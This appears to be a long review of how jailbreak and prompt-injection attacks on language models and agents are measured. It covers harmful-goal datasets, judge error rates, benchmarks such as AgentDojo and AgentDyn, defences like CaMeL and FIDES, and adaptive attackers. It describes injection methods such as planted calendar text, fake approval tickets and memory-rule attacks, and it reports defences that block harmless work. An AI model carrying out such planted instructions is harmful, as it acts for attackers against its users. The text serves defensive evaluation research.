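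*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts jailbreaks instead of goals. It defines a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one risk area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and reports how many of these the testers found for each model. A jailbreak that succeeds 70% of the time in its best risk area is therefore not counted. The total also depends on how the testers search. On Grok 4.5, they found 63 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, and 385 among 500 expert-guided combinations.

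The right number of attempts to allow in a test depends on the attacker the tester has in mind. Somebody who runs an open model on their own computer can try thousands of times, while a company may suspend an account after a few dozen suspicious requests. When it is unclear which attacker to assume, a curve showing the success rate at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts would be more useful than any single figure.

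### Inherited sets of harmful goals

Most jailbreak researchers take their goals from a few public sets, of which three are best known. Andy Zou and colleagues released the oldest, AdvBench, in 2023 alongside GCG. It has 520 harmful prompts. *TwinBreak* (2025), a paper on attacks against safety training, notes that some of them are very similar, which lets one weakness count several times. HarmBench followed in 2024 with less repetition and its own classifier for judging answers. JailbreakBench, also from 2024, has 100 harmful goals, the JBB-Behaviors that Luo and Han use. It also has harmless versions of these goals, which help to reveal needless refusals.

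All three remain in use. *ALTSTEER* (August 2026), a method for steering models from flat refusals to constructive alternatives, includes AdvBench and JailbreakBench among its tests. Several studies in this section use HarmBench, but not always the same set of goals. Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 goals from a test set they describe as having 400, while Xu and colleagues used 200 and Feng and colleagues 159. Two papers can therefore both report "success on HarmBench" after testing different goals.

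Prompt wording is another weakness. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that AdvBench and HarmBench are full of openly alarming phrases such as "commit identity theft", which even unskilled criminals rarely use. A filter that reacts to such phrases could do well on these sets and badly on real misuse. This matters less when an attack rewrites the goal before sending it, as many do, but it applies fully to tests that send the requests unchanged.

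Some goals are not harmful. JailbreakRadar's 160 prompts cover 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of large AI companies. Plain requests succeeded on 31% to 52% of the prompts, depending on the model, and on 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts to check whether the models were really that unsafe. One prompt in the adult content category asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids.

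Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. A helpful answer would clearly have broken the policy for only one prompt; two were clearly allowed and seven were borderline. Many of the prompts asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign materials, without naming a campaign. In a few cases, Llama 3 asked for more details. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues consider that conclusion misleading. Their detailed check covers only ten prompts, so it does not show how many of the other 150 have the same fault.

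Harmless goals in a test make an ordinary model look unsafe. They also inflate the score of a defence that refuses too much, since every needless refusal counts as a blocked attack. The resampling result is weaker for the same reason, because it used the same 160 prompts and some of the 83% were presumably harmless answers.

Comparing attack success rates between categories of prompts can also mislead. A model will look more vulnerable in a category whose prompts are milder or easier to answer harmlessly. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate exam in another. The comparison would make sense if each category's prompts were a fair sample of what real users ask, but the people who compile the prompts rarely have such a sample.

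### How a judge's errors change the rate

Suppose now that two tests use the same sensible goals and the same number of attempts. The judge can still make their results incomparable. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. (This is a different quantity from a defence's false positive rate, which concerns harmless requests.) Real successes add $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha$ to the reported rate and failures add $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$, so the expected result is

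$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally vulnerable. Attacks on each succeed half of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet one system scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. The arithmetic works if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Successes counted in 100 attempts |
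|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 38 + 8 = 46 |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 45 + 15 = 60 |

A reader would conclude that System A is safer, even though only the judge's errors differ between the two systems. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this, even if it were reported separately for each system.

If the tester knows both error rates, solving the equation for $\alpha$ removes the bias:

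$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

For System B this gives $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30) = 0.5$, the correct value. But somebody has to label enough answers from each system by hand to estimate the two rates.

False positives matter most when a defence works well. Take a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and a defence that cuts the true success rate from 40% to 2%. The reported rate falls from 39% to 6.7%, so a 95% reduction looks like an 83% reduction. Even a perfect defence would have a reported rate of 5%. Adding the defence may also change the judge's error rates. Plain refusals are easy to judge, but some defences produce stranger output. Schwinn and colleagues suspect that judges are less accurate on the garbled text that circuit breaking can cause, although they did not test any defences. Judges could also make many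 errors on ProAct, a defence that answers attackers with harmless text made to look like a successful attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues collected real cases of uneven errors by judges. Two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as compliance, but rarely made this error with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT reversed the ranking, with 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. Attacks can also differ in how often they cause judging errors. Those that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may make the model ramble, and some judges count rambling as harmful.

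### How accurate current judges are

Early keyword judges counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 23% for one such rule, measured against the majority view of three experts. Newer judges can do better, but their accuracy varies widely.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled for HarmBench. Gao reports each judge's precision, which is the share of its claimed successes that are real, and its recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. These figures are enough to work out the attack success rate that each judge would have reported:

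| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a short rubric | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a short rubric | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a short rubric | 89% | 6% | 3% |

Human labellers found about 45% of the answers harmful. Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which removes the false positives. This lowers the HarmBench classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. The correction doesn't help with the small Qwen models, whose main fault is missing real successes. Those models are weak judges by current standards, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so their low recall is little evidence about larger models. But a precise judge can still be a poor one, and using these small models would make almost any defence look excellent.

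Schwinn and colleagues reached the most pessimistic conclusion, that judges are barely better than chance. They attacked four open models with 100 HarmBench goals, and people rated 6,642 of the answers. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges they tested averaged between 50% and 60% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy also varied with the combination of attack and target model. Averaging several judges did not solve the problem, because the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

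The "coin flip" applies only to difficult cases, however. Labelling everything would have cost too much, so Schwinn and colleagues had people rate only answers that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That left out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. Judges would score much better on a complete set of answers, though the hard cases are the ones that decide whether a defence looks good. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but also states that the least harmful ratings were the most common.)

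*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a milder version of the same problem, from an October audit of a more ordinary mix of answers. Two people labelled 1,200 answers from 15 models without knowing the verdicts of the judge, WildGuard. The researchers had predicted that WildGuard would be at least 90% accurate. Its accuracy was 88%, and its agreement with the human labels beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.52. It missed few real successes, but on two sets of adversarial prompts, about 40% of the successes it reported for the main group of models were false.

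False successes were also the most common error in tests of agents, where the judge checks what the agent did. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes audits in which the judges agreed with people on 94% and 98% of the sampled cases, and every mistake was a failed attack counted as a success. If this pattern is common, many published rates are too high and many defences are somewhat better than they look. Gao's results are a reason not to assume this for every judge.

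JailMeter, from July 2026, tries to prevent false successes by removing distractions. Jailbreaks often produce answers full of role-play, code or disclaimers, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who describe the method in *JailMeter*, think this material misleads judges. Their system works in steps, each carried out by a language model with its own instructions:

1. It splits the answer into short pieces.
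2. It picks out the pieces that bear on the original harmful question.
3. It scores this selection for relevance and conciseness, and uses the comments to improve it until the combined score stops rising.
4. It decides from the selected pieces alone whether the answer understood the question and answered it completely.

Huang and colleagues tested JailMeter on 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, after removing explicit refusals. It agreed with the human labels on 97.3% of them. Only 73 of the answers were successes, so a judge that labelled every answer a failure would have scored 77.9%, the same as one method based on LlamaGuard. JailMeter did much better than that, missing four successes and wrongly counting five failures as successes. Using only the final step reduced its accuracy to 87.9%, and leaving out the feedback reduced it to 90.9%, which suggests that the cleaning helps. JailMeter is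 slow, taking about ten model calls and 54 seconds per answer. A small model trained to imitate the whole process scored 95.2% with one call and 19 seconds per answer.

The measured success rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. In the same test, people counted 22% of the answers as successful attacks. The published precision and recall of two other judges imply that JailbreakRadar's judge would have given a rate of about 92% on these answers, and StrongREJECT about 8%.

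Part of this spread comes from different definitions of success. Huang and colleagues require a complete answer, like one from a model with no safety training. JailbreakRadar's judge accepts an answer that shows willingness to help, as long as it adds something and stays on topic. Schwinn and colleagues' human raters counted partial compliance as harmful, even when the instructions would not have worked. A vague, partial answer could therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in another. For a defence against weapons instructions, the stricter definition seems closer to the danger, although an attacker can combine partial answers from several requests.

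Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, independently tested six judges, including JailMeter, on two sets of human-labelled answers. The five that needed a language model all used the same one. JADES, which breaks the harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, came first on both sets. It was 92.3% accurate on one and 95.2% on the other, which JailMeter's creators had built and on which JailMeter had previously led. StrongREJECT came second on both.

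The language model inside the judge probably explains much of the difference. Huang and colleagues ran JailMeter on GPT-4o mini, which had also written all the test answers. Its accuracy fell to 91.2% when they switched to the larger GPT-4o, and to 79.4% with a small Qwen model. StrongREJECT's accuracy on the same test set was 80.9% in Huang's experiment and 93.0% in Mu's. A paper that names its judging method but not the model running it omits a detail that can change the result by more than ten percentage points.

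Schwinn and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with judge errors. One is to require several flagged answers before counting a goal as achieved, which protects against isolated false positives. The other is to test only on goals that judges handle consistently. Selecting 41 such goals raised average judge accuracy to 70%. This makes the measurement more reliable but changes what it covers, because it may exclude harms that are hard to judge but still worth preventing, such as subtle propaganda.

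### What to report, and when rates are unnecessary

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for anyone who wants to compare success rates:

- Define what the test measures, including the attacker's goals and resources and what counts as success.
- Choose quantities that support the intended claim, with the same counting rule on both sides.
- Check that complying with each prompt really would be a success by that definition.
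- Report the judge's accuracy separately for each target system and attack method, and correct the results statistically if it varies much.

For a test of defences, the last recommendation should also include checking the judge with and without each defence. Timm and colleagues already break down their judge's errors by model and risk area, so this is feasible, at least for a well-staffed team. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers do not define their success rate clearly, and that the published code often omits the calculation. Researchers can seldom fill these gaps afterwards unless they kept detailed records. With little effort, they could publish the verdict on every attempt, which would let readers apply their own counting rule.

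The critique does not apply to all red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Much red-teaming aims to find examples of failure, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for. One confirmed jailbreak disproves a claim that a system cannot be broken, and a developer can start fixing the fault without knowing how often it occurs. Red-teamers need a success rate only if they want to claim that the system is weaker than another or that the fix has made it safer.

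## Benchmarks for prompt injection in agents

A jailbreak test usually ends with a text to judge, while a prompt injection test of an agent ends with actions, such as sending emails or transferring money. Most of these actions are harmless in themselves. Whether paying a bill is legitimate or theft, for example, depends on whether the instruction came from the user or from a stranger's web page. Testers therefore check whether the agent carried out the attacker's task and whether it still carried out the user's.

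Checking an agent's actions avoids some of the problems with using a language model as a judge. In a simulated mailbox, a short program can check whether the agent sent the email the attacker wanted. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses such programs partly because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over a judge that reads it. It became the standard benchmark, and most later papers on defences report results on it.

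### From a task to a score

AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. One of its workspace tasks asks how many appointments the user has on 15 May 2024 and what they are about. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to send an email to an outsider. A test then runs as follows:

1. The software fills a calendar and a mailbox with invented data and puts the attacker's text in one of the calendar entries.
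2. The agent receives the user's question and a list of tools, including one that reads the calendar and one that sends email.
3. The agent reads the calendar, and the planted text arrives along with the real appointments.
4. The agent answers the question, sends the email, does both, or does neither.
5. One program checks the answer and any changes to the data to decide whether the agent did the user's task. Another checks whether it sent the attacker's email.

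A user task paired with an attacker's task is called a security case. Debenedetti and colleagues compute three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

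Suppose that in 100 security cases the agent does only the user's task 60 times, only the attacker's 10 times, both 15 times and neither 15 times. The attack success rate is 25% and the utility under attack is 60%. Some later papers count the user's task as done even if the agent also did the attacker's, which would raise the utility under attack to 75%. As in jailbreak tests, the attack success rate means little without a measure of utility.

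### What AgentDojo contains

The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker's tasks. Pairing them within each setting gives 629 security cases:

$$\underbrace{40 \times 6}_{\text{workspace}} + \underbrace{21 \times 5}_{\text{Slack}} + \underbrace{20 \times 7}_{\text{travel}} + \underbrace{16 \times 9}_{\text{banking}} = 629.$$

Later papers often use a version with 949 cases. All the added cases are in the workspace setting, whose share of the total rose from 38% to 59%. The settings differ greatly in difficulty, so this shift can change the overall attack success rate even if the agent stays the same. For example, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, far above the model's average.

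In the original tests, no model completed more than 66% of the user tasks, even without an attack. The best single attack succeeded on GPT-4o in just under half of the cases. Attacks often succeeded less on weaker models because these models failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had diverted them, so a low attack success rate can reflect a lack of capability. In the travel setting, for example, no attack got a model to both book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details.

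Debenedetti and colleagues also tested four defences on GPT-4o. The most effective was a tool filter, which has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data. An agent summarising emails, for example, would keep the tool for reading them and drop the one for sending them. The filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It does not help if the tools cannot be chosen in advance, or if the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attacker's, as in 17% of the test cases.

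### A simple filter and some faulty tests

In October 2025 a very simple defence achieved almost perfect scores. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, placed two filters between the agent and its tools, each a language model with a fixed prompt. The Minimizer removes private details that a tool does not need from the agent's requests. The Sanitizer rewrites whatever a tool returns, leaving out anything that looks like a planted instruction. These are some of their AgentDojo results with GPT-4o:

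| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Both filters | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |

CaMeL restricts the agent by design. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce its published figures, so its row repeats them. The Sanitizer matched CaMeL's security with much higher utility, though it reduced benign utility by nine points, with overlapping margins of error.

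The paper overstates its results when it claims "perfect security" on four benchmarks. The Sanitizer cut the attack success rate from 56.1% to zero on τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks to which the researchers added data theft. But 0.3% of attacks still succeeded on InjecAgent and 16.3% on Agent Security Bench. When attackers adapted to the defence, 30% of their attacks succeeded in AgentDojo's Slack setting.

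Bhagwatkar and colleagues take the high scores largely as evidence that the benchmarks are too easy, and they found faults in three of them. In some AgentDojo cases, the planted text replaces information that the user's task needs. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the injection has overwritten the amount, no agent can pay it correctly, however well it resists the attack. Some of the checks are also too strict. One task asks the agent to send a colleague a summary. The check requires exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sends the right summary and then a second message fails.

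Correcting these faults raised an undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%, in runs that used a different stock attack from the one in the table above. Some of the loss of utility that earlier papers attributed to injections therefore came from faults in the tests.

Agent Security Bench had a worse fault. It added the attacker's tools to those the agent had selected, then counted any use of the attacker's tools as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose from all the tools itself, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. The benchmark also measured utility by whether the agent had called the expected tools, so a model could get a perfect utility score by calling every available tool. InjecAgent does not measure utility. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend abandoning both benchmarks and using their corrected version of AgentDojo.

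### Defences that do not carry over

A defence that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a platform for checking this, with interchangeable attacks, defences, datasets and scoring methods. Its own tests mostly involve ordinary language model applications, not agents. The model gets an instruction, such as a question to answer, and a document containing an injection. The 13 datasets cover question answering, summarising, searching and code. The attacker wants the answer to include a phishing link, an advertisement, a false notice that the user's access has expired, or a fake system error.

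Since these attacks produce text, a language model judges them. The researchers checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and found 98 correct.

PIArena tested eight defences. PISanitizer, DataFilter and PromptArmor try to remove the planted instructions, and SecAlign++ trains the model to ignore them. The other four detect and block contaminated documents. The next table shows utility on PIArena's own datasets when there is no attack, then attack success rates on those datasets and four other benchmarks. SEP consists of general instructions, AgentDojo and AgentDyn test agents, and WASP uses web pages.

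| Defence | Utility, PIArena | ASR, PIArena | ASR, SEP | ASR, AgentDojo | ASR, AgentDyn | ASR, WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 56% | 72% | 42% | 40% | 37% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 11% | 3% | 7% | 7% | 38% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 37% | 1% | 8% | 3% | 27% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 50% | 69% | 6% | 1% | 37% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 26% | 29% | 32% | 39% | 25% |
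| PromptGuard | 66% | 30% | 0% | 22% | 28% | 2% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 27% | 0% | 15% | 4% | 0% |

PromptGuard stopped every attack on SEP but missed more than a fifth on AgentDojo. PISanitizer worked well on every benchmark except WASP, where it made no difference. Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack, but mostly because it blocked harmless documents too. Within PIArena, the same kind of attack succeeded against PromptGuard 24% of the time on short encyclopedia passages and 85% of the time on long government reports. On the reports, it succeeded just as often without a defence.

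Some of this variation may come from the target models. The PIArena and SEP columns are for Qwen3-4B, a small model, while most of the AgentDojo and AgentDyn results are for GPT-4o. Comparing AgentDojo with AgentDyn avoids most of this problem, and the defences' results on these two benchmarks differed mainly in utility. DataFilter kept attack success below 10% on both, but its utility fell from 68% on AgentDojo to 25% on AgentDyn. The undefended agent's utility was 52% on AgentDojo and 56% on AgentDyn.

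Geng and colleagues also tested injections that involve the same kind of task as the user's. The user asks a question, and the attacker plants a false answer in the documents without giving any instruction. These attacks succeeded 81% of the time with no defence and 58% with SecAlign++. Attention Tracker stopped almost all of them, but its utility on this dataset was zero. Filters that remove instructions cannot help much because these attacks contain none, and neither the model nor the filter has a way to check the facts. It is debatable whether this is prompt injection or simply misinformation.

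### Nine ways in which injections differ

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, offer a way to describe what a benchmark covers. They argue that nobody can classify an injection from its text alone. "Send the completed report to the address below" is a legitimate instruction if the user asked the agent to follow the document, and an injection if the user only wanted a summary. They therefore classify the planted text together with the user's task and the system, along nine dimensions with two categories each:

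| Dimension | First category | Second category |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The system treats it as untrusted | The system treats it as trusted |
| Fragmentation | One piece of text | Several pieces that work together |
| Visibility | The user can see it | Hidden from the user |
| Readability | A person can understand it directly | It needs translating or decoding |
| Condition | Applies at once | Applies only if something else happens |
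| Agent's state | No lasting change | Changes the agent's memory or settings |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it |
| Effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content of actions or answers |
| User's task | The attack disrupts it | The attack leaves it intact |

Each dimension can determine whether a defence works. For example, a defence that tracks which text came from an untrusted source may fail if an injection gets the agent to save a rule in its memory, because the agent may later read that rule back as trusted guidance.

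The researchers applied this scheme to nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo and WASP. Most attacks were visible, readable, unconditional and in one piece, and had no lasting effects on the agent. Multi-part, conditional and memory attacks appeared mainly in benchmarks that specialise in them. A benchmark's size did not reliably indicate its variety. For example, LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public competition, has 208,095 attacks but only four scenarios.

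Combinations of categories had larger gaps. The nine dimensions form 36 pairs, each with four combinations, for a total of 144. Together, the nine benchmarks missed 19 of these (13%), including 15 of the 36 (42%) that use only categories from the right-hand column. These counts leave out AgentDyn and PIArena, so the field as a whole may have slightly fewer gaps.

To see whether the gaps matter, Chang and colleagues had a language model rewrite 40 AgentDojo cases to be conditional, related to the user's task and aimed only at content. Without any added defence, GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent model, resisted every attack in the original cases but failed on 7 of the 40 rewritten ones. With PromptArmor, it failed on 3 and completed 90% of the user tasks. With CaMeL, it failed on 1 but completed only 27.5% of the tasks.

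With 40 cases, a difference of one or two failures means little. The perfect score on the originals matters more, because no defence can improve on it. It may also overstate how robust recent models are. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) suspect that developers have trained newer models on the widely used attack templates, including AgentDojo's default.

### Defences that restrict what an agent can do

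Meta's Rule of Two is a simple way to limit what a deceived agent can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for enforcing such limits at the point where the agent acts, and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model itself. CaMeL is the best-known design of this kind. The lead author of AgentDojo and several colleagues proposed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on an idea of Willison's from 2023. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be sent to Julie:

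1. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools.
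4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks this record against security policies, which might forbid sending private data to outsiders.

An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but it cannot make the agent send a second email, because the program contains no such step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent keeps to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows. The policies guard against attacks on the data, such as one that changes the recipient of a legitimate email.

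The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the interpreter works correctly. Protecting the data also requires someone to write suitable policies. Even then, an attacker could still make the answer wrong without triggering an extra tool call, for example by biasing a summary so that it recommends a particular hotel.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, uses labels more flexibly. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result takes the stricter of each. Trusted and untrusted text together count as untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a text based on both:

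$$\{A, B, C\} \cap \{B, C, D\} = \{B, C\}.$$

One policy then allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it, and another allows data to be sent only to people permitted to read it. To avoid blocking too much, FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model and can have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about it. A yes-or-no answer leaves little room for an attack, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it.

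With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Hiding the text was not enough by itself, because practical attacks succeeded when the policies were switched off. Costa and colleagues state that their proof of confidentiality covers only direct flows of data, so an observer might still infer something from the order or timing of the agent's actions.

### Testing a guarantee

A zero attack success rate adds little to the case for a defence like CaMeL, because its guarantee is supposed to hold for every possible injection and a test of 949 cases cannot establish that. The test can reveal mistakes in the software, but reviewers also have to check the argument behind the guarantee and decide whether its assumptions fit the system in use.

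Work on systems with several agents shows that the attack success rate can be low even when a defence's security guarantee has failed. In these systems, one agent often passes its results to another as part of an instruction. The second agent treats this as a request from its user, so untrusted text becomes trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that an injection could then add an action to the second agent's plan even though CaMeL protected each agent separately, so the guarantee no longer held for the whole system. On their benchmark, the attack success rate was still only 0.2%, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. They restored the guarantee by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, which reduced the rate to 0.0%. This made the agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models.

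A benchmark is better suited to measuring the drawbacks of CaMeL's guarantee. On AgentDojo, CaMeL's benign utility was 53.6%, about 29 points below the undefended agent in Bhagwatkar's experiments, though the two figures come from different papers. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens. Under attack, it did slightly better than the undefended agent (54.5% against 50.0%).

Even this comparison may make CaMeL look better than it is, because AgentDojo suits agents that plan ahead. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data are. Forwarding the top three emails to a colleague is data-independent, but doing whatever is due today on a to-do list is not, because the agent has to read the list before it can plan its tool calls. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require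 the agent to change its plan along the way.

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn, which has 60 tasks and 560 security cases in shopping, software development and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. A defence that ignores all outside instructions therefore fails. AgentDyn also places injections where an outsider could realistically put them, such as in an advertising banner. By contrast, AgentDojo puts one in the main text of a web page that belongs to an innocent acquaintance of the user.

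These are some of their results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63% | 31% |
| Tool filter | 8% | 4% |
| Progent | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

Progent updates the agent's permissions as it works, and DRIFT checks departures from an initial plan. Both kept more utility than CaMeL, whose zero attack success rate is uninformative here because CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison.

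Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's failure to its fixed plan, and *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) raises the same objection. Missing policies may also have contributed. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark study, left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each setting. *AutoDojo* also classifies 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user, so vague requests cannot be the whole explanation. A benchmark is unrepresentative if every task requires replanning or if hardly any do, so an operator would need to know how common such tasks are in its own service.

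Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist injections, achieved the best compromise on AgentDyn, with 55% utility and a 9% attack success rate. But Geng and colleagues measured only 7% utility for the related SecAlign++ on the same benchmark, so this result seems to depend heavily on the model or the set-up.

Planning ahead is harder still for agents that operate a computer from what they see on the screen, because each click normally depends on what has just appeared. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a planner that writes out every branch it expects to need before the agent sees anything. Agents using this design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. The design needs further protection because an attacker could still mislead the agent into following the wrong branch.

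Software outside the agent can also enforce its permissions. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), an operating system kernel gives the agent access only to the functions it needs for the current task. On AgentDojo's banking and Slack cases, this reduced the attack success rate of GPT-4o mini from 46–49% to 6–7%. The researchers took the list of permitted functions from AgentDojo's solutions and say a careful developer would grant the same ones. Real developers would not have these solutions, so they would probably grant too many or too few permissions.

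*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that manage computer networks, where an unauthorised change can cause an outage. Of its 130 scenarios, 80 contain attacks, such as a support ticket that falsely claims a manager has approved a change. Another 10 test whether a defence is too restrictive: the change really has been approved, and the agent should make it. The researchers ran every scenario on three small models.

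Without a defence, the agents took an unsafe action in 82.5% of the 240 attack runs. Banning the tool that changes configurations cut this to 5% but also blocked every approved change. A third approach compared each proposed change with the official approval record. It allowed every approved change and no unsafe actions, which implies a true rate of unsafe actions below about 1.6% for attacks like these. This approach relies on the attacker being unable to alter the approval record.

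## Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

AgentDojo and most of the other injection benchmarks described so far are usually run as static tests, in which every defence faces the same attacks, written in advance. A real attacker who fails can try something else, and may know which defence is in use.

These two situations call for different numbers. Let $s(a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against a defended system. A static test with $n$ attacks usually reports their average. An operator who expects a determined attacker needs to know about the best attack in $\mathcal{A}$, the set of everything the attacker could send:

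$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(a_i) \quad\text{versus}\quad \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} s(a).$$

Testers cannot try every possible text, so they cannot calculate the maximum attack success rate. The strongest attack they find gives only a lower limit, which can be far below the maximum. For example, a filter that blocked 50 known injections by their exact wording would have a 0% attack success rate on a test made of those 50, but might stop nothing else.

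*AutoDojo* gives two reasons why a near-zero attack success rate may reveal little about a defence. The target model may resist the attacks without the defence, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with all but 0.3% of AgentDojo's standard attacks. The defence may also react to superficial features of the standard attacks. To check for this second problem, the researchers gave an automated attacker six rounds to revise its injections, using only each version's success rate as feedback. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the attack success rate rose from 0.0% to 28.0% against the filter PIGuard, but only from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which restricts the agent's actions, so the static test had ranked the two defences in the wrong order.

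The success rate of adaptive attacks also depended on the user's request. Attacks on the agent with PIGuard succeeded 17% of the time when the user spelled out the whole task, but 54% when the user left the choice of action to a document. CaMeL and ROPE, a similar defence, resisted adaptive attacks much better than the filters did.

### The same mistake with images

Researchers who study image classifiers, programs that label pictures, met this problem years earlier. An adversarial example is a picture changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make the classifier give the wrong label. The usual threat model sets an exact limit on the change, such as at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 for each colour value. Standard attacks use the classifier's gradients to find the most damaging change within that limit.

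Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference. Seven stopped the standard attacks by making the gradients useless, but did not make the classifier much more robust. Attacks designed for these seven overcame six completely and one partly, within the limits that the original papers set. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on fresh attacks against itself, did not have this fault. One classifier trained this way still labelled 47% of the pictures correctly under attack.

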